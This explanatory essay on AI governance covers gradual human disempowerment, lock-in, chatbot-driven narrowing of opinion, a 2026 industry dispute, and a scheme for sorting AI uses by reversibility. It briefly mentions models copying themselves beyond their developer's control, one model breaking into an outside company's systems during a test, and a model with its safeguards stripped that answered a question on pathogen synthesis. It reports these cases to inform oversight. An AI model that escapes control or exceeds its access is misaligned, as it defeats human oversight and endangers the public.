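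*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to hoping for disasters at all, since the purpose of AI safety work is to prevent them. But people can prepare for a disaster without hoping for one. Legislators could draft a law now and agree on what evidence would bring it to a vote. Developers could promise that if a model copied itself to machines outside their control, they would suspend it and every model trained in the same way until outside investigators had found the cause. That promise would make it harder for them to call the incident a minor bug.

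## How tolerable changes could add up to a permanent loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their future without any disaster to warn them. They could make many small decisions to let AI do more, each sensible and easy to reverse individually, and later find that they could no longer undo their combined effect.

### How reversible steps become irreversible

Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes a year, 60 of it from people's work. Every year it permits one more change that replaces some workers with AI. Each change lowers revenue from taxes on work by 4 and raises revenue from taxes on AI companies' profits by 9, so total revenue rises by 5. Before approving each change, legislators ask whether they could afford to reverse it the following year, and they always could. Reversing the first would cost 5 out of 105, and reversing the fourteenth would cost 5 out of 170,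 so each change looks more affordable to undo than the last.

Over the same 14 years, the cost of reversing all the changes rises from 5 to 70, and people lose the means to insist on it. Suppose the government cares only about revenue, and people can pressure it only by refusing to work. After 13 changes, taxes on work still bring in 8, so a strike would cost the government more than the 5 it would lose by reversing the latest change, and it gives way. The fourteenth change is no bigger than the first and passes the same test, but after it those taxes bring in only 4, so the government would rather put up with a strike than reverse the change.

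With the seventh change, undoing everything at once would cost the government 35, while a strike would cost it only 32, so from then on a strike could no longer force a full reversal. People could still have won one reversal at a time, and each would have made the next strike more powerful. Real governments also answer to voters and care about more than revenue, so the example exaggerates the danger. But legislators could easily make the same mistake of considering what a reversal would cost without considering who would be able to demand one.

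### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken people's influence over economies, states and cultures in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

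In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people have that money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose income and companies have less reason to please them. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. Young people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so some skills may disappear before AI can fully replace them.

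States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. By contrast, the autocratic rulers of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that drew its income from AI companies and its security from machines would have fewer reasons to listen to its citizens.

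Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies would also have such institutions before AI arrived, so weaker incentives need not destroy them. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its offices, courts and army, and AI might end that dependence too.

The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the threatening persona of Microsoft's chatbot. Users shared their Sydney conversations online, the posts became training data, and people could later use a few lines of text to get other companies' models to behave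 like Sydney.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another would only move the problem. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might live comfortably but have little say in what the economy was for. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some people could not afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to slow the process but say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

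### Erosion that ends in a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different route to a permanent loss, accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given criminals a way into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have coped, but in this one markets crash, people believe false stories about who is to blame, and governments are too divided to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

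Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and the evidence on recovery suggests that they probably could. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a collapse. That might make it harder to reverse, because the institutions that had stopped responding to people would still be working.

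*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism matters more for Kasirzadeh's scenario. Companies need stable supplies of chips, electricity and money to build better models, so a series of crises might slow AI progress and give people time to respond.

In both accounts, it is hard to know what to withdraw. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), no single system or event causes a gradual loss of control, which means much of the risk has to be managed after deployment, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

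### Whether a loss could last for millions of years

Later generations have often won back influence that earlier ones lost, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent this in the future. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely. Examples include extinction and a world in which every powerful group holds a narrow set of values and is very unlikely to adopt others.

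To last that long, an institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems, but an institution could store an entire AI system with knowledge of the founders' views and consult it. Stored data decays, so the institution would keep several copies and, for each digit, use the value that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a particular digit over a century, the chance that most copies have that digit wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies in different places.

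The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. AI systems that learn from experience might change their goals, but the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision. At the extreme, it could forbid any thinking that might lead to new values. Finally, it would have to defeat its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues think it could do this if it already dominated the world and had enough loyal machines to watch everyone else.

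They are fairly sure about the storage and the defence, and less sure that an AI system's goals would stay fixed. They claim that such an institution is possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to do so. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people didn't age. Ending old age would therefore do little to keep a regime in power, and most of the stability would have to come from the loyal machines and the lack of outside rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who has made a similar case for lock-in, calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

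Lock-in could also happen gradually. A dominant group might secure enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend it to a few centuries. The arrangement might become permanent without anyone ever choosing to make it so. Some permanence could be good, however. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want basic rights to last, or an institution that only a democratic vote or moral reflection could change.

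### Whether chatbots are already narrowing opinion

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose messages then help to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a model of this loop in which a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements and also consults an AI system, which combines everyone's estimates. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. What happens next depends on the value of

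(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each person's view, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI system's view. A weight of 1 means trusting another view as much as one's own. If the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, confidence grows faster than evidence and the group settles permanently on a wrong answer. With 100 people, setting both weights at 0.09 gives a product of 0.81, and raising them to 0.11 gives 1.21, which is enough to lock in a wrong answer.

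A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily lock in false beliefs if people barely trusted it, although the formula seems to imply that it would. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI system did the same and gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the result would equal λ₂, and false beliefs would take hold only if people trusted the AI system more than themselves. The danger therefore depends heavily on how developers train their models on users' opinions.

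Qiu and colleagues next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. In each round the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On every topic the group ended up near one extreme. Because the same model played everyone, including the authority, this result may reflect the model's tendencies more than how people behave.

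They also studied about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a fall after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

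Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety fell after the updates, and they call their evidence preliminary. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their beliefs. The data don't show that anyone's beliefs became false or hard to change. Researchers could test for changes in belief more directly by giving volunteers a browser extension that alters some chatbots' answers at random, then comparing the volunteers' opinions months later.

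### Who could object along the way

The best reason to doubt that a gradual process would end in a permanent loss is that voters and owners have many chances to stop it. Only people can vote, including those who lose their jobs, and shareholders can dismiss managers who let AI make bad decisions. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. Democratic control could fail this way, but that doesn't mean it will. In the tax example, people could have reversed the whole process if they had started by the thirteenth year.

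Owning wealth may protect people's influence less than it appears to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose influence to a more productive group, but because the entrepreneurs were also people, it doesn't show whether AI systems could ever be such a group.

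Competition makes lock-in less likely, because the institution Finnveden and colleagues describe must have no serious rivals. But it also pushes each company and country to hand decisions to AI before the others do. A country that refused might preserve its citizens' influence but lose its own influence abroad. Breaking up a large AI company would therefore help prevent a single ruler from taking over, but it could speed up the handover of decisions to AI.

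People may also be right to delegate. If AI drives more safely than people, keeping human drivers means more deaths. Patients leave many decisions to surgeons without losing control of their lives, since they can refuse an operation or choose another surgeon. Delegation becomes a loss of influence when people can no longer take back the decisions they delegated.

### The November 2026 dispute

In late 2026, people at AI companies disagreed publicly about whether to accept a future in which humans lose their influence. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged a Harvard audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people accept this future because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI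 Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his own view rather than OpenAI's. A week earlier, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule over people. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other option.

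Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". A spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

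Rivals took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

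Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating "slogans" about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original report. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei.

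Everyone who spoke for a company said they want people to stay in charge. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for any one task, but much of governing consists of tasks. Officials draft laws, assess taxes, decide who gets benefits and plan budgets. A government could give each of these to AI in turn without deciding to let AI govern. The companies' statements of principle don't set a limit on how many of these tasks AI should take over.

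Amodei does draw one line, at AI that builds more capable AI without meaningful human supervision. His own company shows how gradually people might approach that line. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). It's unclear from that figure alone whether engineers still understand the code and could reject it.

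### Signs that reversal is getting harder

The gradual disempowerment thesis is hard to test because the economy could thrive whether or not humans are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple scenario in which wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not prove that humans will keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and how well democratic processes still influence policy.

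These figures mostly show how much people have delegated. To learn whether people could take back what they delegated, researchers also need to observe attempts to do so. The table lists both kinds of evidence, along with other explanations that researchers would have to rule out.

| What to measure | Worrying sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue that comes from people's work | It falls for many years | The government has cut taxes on wages |
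| Time a public service needs to return a task to people | It grows with each rehearsal | The task itself has become harder |
| How often officials reject deliberate errors planted in AI advice | They reject fewer each year | The planted errors have become subtler |
| Popular proposals to restrict AI | They fail more often than equally popular proposals on other subjects | They are badly drafted |
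| Money AI systems spend without a person's approval | It grows faster than the economy | Most of it goes on small routine purchases |
| Range of opinions among chatbot users | It narrows in randomised experiments | New evidence has persuaded people |

The thesis would look weaker if AI took on much more work over the next ten years while governments and companies still took tasks back as quickly and cheaply as before. It would look stronger if several of these measures worsened together in countries with different laws and cultures. Nobody knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous.

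No single agency would see the whole pattern. Kasirzadeh recommends that the bodies overseeing different sectors share their data, much as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. In the tax example, a government that tracked the revenue from people's work could have paused after the tenth change, when that work still brought in 20 and a strike could have reversed the changes one by one.

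## Sorting AI risks into those to try locally and those to gate beforehand

Governments cannot follow every use of AI closely, and for most uses they don't need to. A school can replace a bad AI-generated timetable with last year's, but nobody can undo a pandemic that a model helped someone start. Officials can ask whether people would notice a harm in time, and whether they could withdraw its cause, repair the damage and still be able to choose differently later. The answers can help officials decide which AI projects people may try freely, which they may try under limits, and which need gating. Gating means requiring evidence of safety or permission before an action.

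### A procedure with three outcomes

Sorting particular proposals makes more sense than sorting whole models. A shop can use a language model to write advertisements with little danger, but a welfare office might use the same model to decide who loses benefits. Each proposal should state the use, the number of people it will affect and whether anyone outside the provider will hold the weights.

Officials also need a bad outcome to judge the proposal by. If they consider only the likeliest outcome, nearly everything will look safe, and if they consider anything someone can imagine, nothing will. A workable compromise is the worst outcome for which someone can describe every step and which present evidence doesn't rule out. Officials can then go through these steps:

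1. If even that outcome would be minor, let people try the project, whether or not they could undo it.
2. If the outcome would be grave and nobody could stop it once it had begun, require evidence or permission first.
3. If serious effects could reach people outside the jurisdiction, confine them. If that is impossible, gate the project and give the other governments a say.
4. For everything else, ask the four questions. If all the answers are favourable, let people try the project and correct mistakes through complaints, courts and ordinary regulation. If any answer is unfavourable, allow a trial only under limits that deal with it.

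Legislators should define "grave" beforehand, perhaps by a number of deaths, such as 50, because officials under pressure to approve a project will be tempted to loosen the definition. A project that could kill one person would then pass the second step but still face limits at the fourth, because death is irreversible.

The third step matters even when a harm is easy to repair within one country. Suppose a country's banks adopt a faulty fraud filter that also blocks payments to people abroad. The country can switch off the filter and compensate its citizens, but the people abroad can't vote there and may find it hard to sue.

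### How existing laws treat reversibility

The EU AI Act contains an explicit but blunt test of reversibility. The Act puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and the European Commission can add to the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, including whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, so officials cannot claim that a refund makes up for a lost home. But the Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of those three things, so the test can hardly ever keep a use off the list. Officials also cannot use the test to distinguish a job applicant whose interview comes a week late from one who never gets into the profession.

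Article 60 of the Act, which covers testing high-risk systems on real people before they go on sale, makes better use of the idea. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, a company may run such a test only if the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". The company also needs an approved plan, although an authority's silence for 30 days can count as approval. The test may last six months, extendable by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and may leave at any time. The company must be ready to recall the system and must pay for damage under ordinary liability law.

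Article 60's condition that outputs be reversible suits a hiring tool, because a manager can ignore its ranking, but not a car that brakes too late. In July 2026, a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, adding Article 60a, which lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. The new article repeats most of Article 60's conditions but omits the one on reversible outputs. If it had kept that condition, nobody could test a driverless car on a European road. Countries must still ensure "a high level of protection", and the obvious way is to require evidence of safety before the test begins.

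The same regulation bans the sale of AI systems that readily produce sexual deepfakes and lack adequate safeguards. Prevention suits this harm because nobody can take the images back.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It lists six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, including "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers lasting changes that need extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. The Code names four risks that every company must assess: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that companies must complete the Code's whole process before they release such a model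 in the EU. This is a form of gating, but the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A quick report can stop a power failure from spreading but can't help someone who has already died, which may explain why companies have longer to report a death, even though a death can't be reversed. But a quick report could still prevent another death, which is a good reason to shorten the ten days. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so the rule doesn't shorten the detection lag.

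American states have defined the worst risks by their size instead. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to risks of death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or of more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the three kinds of model conduct that the definition covers: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's or user's control.

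By this definition, a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage would count even if insurers repaid all of it, but one that killed 40 people would not, unless it also injured many others or did enormous damage. The definition still covers much of what needs gating, because a weapon or a runaway system would be hard to withdraw. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, calls it "largely a transparency law". Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are valuable because a loss of control could begin before a model is released.

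New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are much like California's and include publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure instead. The state's financial regulator received broad powers to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The regulator could perhaps use these powers to make companies say which harms they could not reverse.

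The Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026 but has revealed little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. If so, it covers only models that could still be withdrawn after a mistake. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, and he sees no reason to exempt that version from the same scrutiny.

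Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards, see what the model can then do, and advise the developer before it publishes anything. Critics say reviewing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, and this answers them better than MacCarthy's reply that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail, and compares this to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is fair for companies that host models but weaker for someone who already has the files, who can make free copies for strangers as a gun owner can't.

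### What sandboxes have taught so far

Governments usually let companies try something under limits through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial of a product or rule under relaxed legal requirements. The EU AI Act required every member state to have an AI sandbox running by August 2026, but the July regulation postponed the deadline by a year. The EU's AI Office may also open one for the whole Union.

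These sandboxes relax the rules very little. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith aren't fined, but most of the Act's duties begin only when a product goes on the market, after the trial. Data protection law still applies in full. Companies mainly gain advice and a report they can later use as evidence of compliance. Spain ran an early pilot with a dozen high-risk systems and used what it learned to publish practical guides to the Act. The guides may save other companies time, but they don't show whether the systems in the pilot harmed anyone.

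Under a 2024 law, Utah runs a sandbox in which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend or soften particular rules for an individual company for a year, with one possible extension. The office also studied mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature drew on that work for a law requiring them to disclose that they are not human.

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs that people often abuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. These limits are sensible because a doctor has already prescribed each medicine once. But 250 checks will reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, the doctors would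 have a 78% chance of seeing none in those 250 checks.

The Texas sandbox opened in January 2026 and lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences and rules. Participants must report every quarter, and the state can't waive certain bans, such as the one on AI meant to encourage self-harm. Even the earliest ones could have two years of testing left, so it is too soon to judge the results.

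Companies also choose whether to join a sandbox, and companies with more to hide have less reason to join. Good results from volunteers may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. A temporary sandbox is no use for testing the release of model weights, because copies will still exist after the trial ends.

### A proposed irreversibility threshold

Duseja proposes a formal threshold that would tell regulators when remedies after the fact are no longer enough. His "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" would assign each harm to one of four tracks:

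- Ordinary remedies, such as fines and product fixes, for harms that people can undo.
- Strict liability for irreversible harms that stay local, so that the company pays even if it was not careless.
- Precautionary design requirements for irreversible harms to a whole system.
- Economic policy, such as retraining, for job losses caused by AI that works as intended.

The last track is a useful addition. If an accounting program works well and its buyers need fewer clerks, a safety regulator has no fault to correct, and the clerks need help from a different part of government.

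The threshold between the second and third tracks is less convincing. A harm crosses it only if people can't restore what was lost, the harm damages trust or the standing of institutions, and it spreads through networks faster than anyone can contain it. These three conditions fit Duseja's main examples, which are mass misinformation and false accusations written by AI. A pandemic would certainly meet the first and third, but someone would have to argue that it also damaged trust before regulators could demand precautions. Otherwise regulators would have only strict liability, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

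Duseja's design requirements have a similar limitation. They include traceable human oversight, a warning when the system is too uncertain, features that slow users down before they share something, and labels showing where content came from. A host can build all of these into its service, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave most of them out.

A more basic objection to any sorting procedure is that people often don't know beforehand whether a harm will be reversible. The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that AI models have gained abilities that surprised their developers, and that tests find only the abilities somebody thought to test. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may realise an open model was too dangerous only after its release and misuse. Familiar technology can surprise officials too, as the number of victims of the benefits scandal surprised the Dutch government.

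But some of the answers don't require a forecast. We know before a release that nobody can recall published weights. A welfare office can count the caseworkers it still employs, and a host can check whether it keeps records. Rehearsing a shutdown can show whether the old procedure still works.

When an answer requires a forecast, the right response to uncertainty depends on the stakes. If the worst outcome is a few hundred wrong bills, a small trial is the best way to find out. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, officials should assume it is irreversible until someone shows otherwise. Either way, the sorting should be provisional, and officials could repeat it every year and whenever a system gains new abilities, many more users or control over something important.

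### Six cases

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| School tutor | Try and correct | Pupils can catch up, and schools can easily stop |
| Hiring tool | Try under limits | Rejected applicants can't see the pattern |
| Driverless car service | Try under limits, with evidence first | Nobody can repair a death, but the operator can stop the cars |
| Benefits system | Try under strict limits | Claimants can't go elsewhere, and lost income can quickly cost them a home |
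| Open-weight model with strong hacking abilities | Gate the release | Nobody can withdraw it, and it crosses borders |
| Model that could help make biological weapons | Gate even hosted access | One answer may be enough, and nobody can recall a pathogen |

A school district should be free to try a hosted AI tutor that explains algebra. If pupils learn less, the district can drop the tutor the following week and offer extra lessons. The main danger is that nobody will notice the problem, which the district can address by introducing the tutor in half its schools first. A chatbot that also offers pupils emotional support should face limits, because bad advice to a child in distress may do harm that extra lessons cannot repair.

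A hiring tool is just as easy to withdraw, but its mistakes are harder to see. Each rejected applicant knows only about their own application, and the employer never learns how well they would have done the job. If many employers buy the same tool, it may also reject the same person at all of them. A trial should involve only a few employers, who keep every application and have people read some of those the tool rejected. If the tool proves unfair, the employers can contact the people it turned down, but this won't fully repair the harm because some will have taken other jobs.

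A company can't fully prove that its driverless cars are safe before they drive on public roads, though some people would prefer that. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars do better. It can't collect that evidence on a test track. But it can show beforehand that its cars handle ordinary hazards at least as well as careful drivers, then start on slower streets in good weather. If the cars still prove dangerous, the operator can stop them quickly, as Waymo did on the freeways.

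A benefits system needs stricter limits than a hiring tool because claimants, unlike job applicants, can't apply elsewhere. The most useful limit is to let the AI approve claims but never refuse claims or stop payments. The government may recover the money from a wrongly approved claim, but a family whose payment is wrongly stopped may lose its home before anyone reads the appeal. Caseworkers would decide all other claims, which saves less money than full automation but keeps them practised at deciding claims.

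A developer should not decide alone whether to release the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking. Independent testers should first measure how much harm people could do with it against present defences. If the harm would be too great, the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service until those defences improve. A gate imposed by one government can only delay the spread of such abilities, but defenders can use the extra time. A release in one country also imposes the risk on everyone else.

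The Code of Practice lets companies skip some steps for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one, provided the earlier model passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. This requirement is useful because it stops a company from repeatedly skipping steps to approve a series of slightly more dangerous models.

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines is not enough to prevent a model from being used for biological weapons, because a user may already have the one answer they needed by the time the developer closes their account. Developers should show that their safeguards work before they offer even hosted access, and give the riskiest abilities only to biologists whose identity and work they have checked. They should also secure the weights against theft before they finish training the model.

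It is hard to tell which models belong in this class. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer would have worked in a laboratory. Regulators need tests that compare what people can do with and without the model. Until they have good tests, they should gate a model when experts think it could plausibly help, since a mistake could kill millions of people.

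### What each sorting mistake costs

Officials can err by letting people try something that needed gating, or by gating something that people could safely have tried.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 proposals. Two would each cause 1,000 units of irreversible harm, and the other 98 would each bring 5 units of benefit a year. Assume that gating always stops a harmful proposal and delays a harmless one by a year. If the regulator lets everything through, the loss is 2,000 units. If it gates everything, the loss is 490. If it sorts the proposals first and gates 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, the expected loss is 298, with 200 from harm and 98 from delay.

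Sorting is the best of these policies when each harmful proposal would do between about 54 and 1,960 units of damage. Below that range, the regulator should let everything through, because the delays would do more damage than the harmful proposals. Above it, the regulator should gate everything, because even a 10% chance of missing a harmful proposal is too great a risk. Officials can apply these rules to whole categories, so they needn't examine every timetable program and shouldn't rely on a quick look to decide which biological models are safe to publish.

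Unlike in the example, the harm from approving a dangerous product is easier to see in practice than the harm from delaying a useful one. People know to blame a regulator that approves a product that kills people, but patients who die because it delayed a good medical tool never learn that the tool would have saved them. Officials may therefore gate too much. Companies have the opposite incentive, since they profit from a release and bear only part of the harm. Kolt adds that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook unlikely disasters, and he recommends giving worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

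The main reason to prefer gating when the harm could be grave is that a government can lift a mistaken gate later but can't take back published weights. However, gates can last too long, because nobody gathers evidence about a product that nobody may use, and established companies may come to like a rule that keeps competitors out. Regulators should decide within a fixed time, publish their reasons and allow appeals. They could also allow small trials of a few borderline projects to check whether their fears were justified, which would fit Kolt's advice to keep experimenting with different kinds of regulation. They should never allow such a trial for a project whose failure could be both grave and irreversible.

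### Moving a case by design

A developer or buyer can often change the answers to the four questions by changing the project. Keeping the weights on the provider's machines usually changes them the most. The hacking model needs gating if its developer wants to publish it, but the developer could instead offer limited hosted access to software makers who want to find flaws in their own software.

A small employer that keeps good records and checks a hiring tool's rejections could reasonably move from a trial under limits to trying the tool and correcting it. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and the tool rejects 1,600. The employer picks 80 of the rejected applications at random and has experienced staff read them without knowing the tool's decision. If the staff would have interviewed 12 of those people, the tool has probably rejected about 240 good applicants. The employer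 can find this out in a week and invite the wrongly rejected applicants to interview before it fills the jobs.

Scaling up in stages helps only if each stage is large enough to reveal the harm people fear. In Utah, doctors would have to check about 3,000 cases instead of 250 to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals. The organisers should also decide in advance which results would let them continue.

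A fallback can move a project into a less restrictive class, but the project may have to move back if it loses that fallback. A school that uses an AI tutor alongside its teachers can stop using it at any time. If the school dismisses half its mathematics teachers because the tutor works so well, it can no longer stop mid-year, and the district should then treat the tutor as a trial that needs limits.

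Insurance makes repair more likely. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay $50 million in claims, so its victims may win in court and still get nothing. If the law requires insurance, they have someone else to claim from, and the insurer has a reason to charge more for a system with poor records. An insurer's refusal to cover a project is a warning, though it may mean only that the technology is too new to price. Insurance can't make a catastrophe acceptable, because no insurer could pay the claims and few people might survive to make them.

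Rehearsing a shutdown shows whether these arrangements work. A welfare office could switch off its AI on a Monday and see whether its caseworkers can still make every payment due that Friday. If they need until the following Wednesday, a real fault would leave some families without money for five days. The office should not give the AI any more of the work until it has hired more caseworkers or set up an emergency fund to cover those days.
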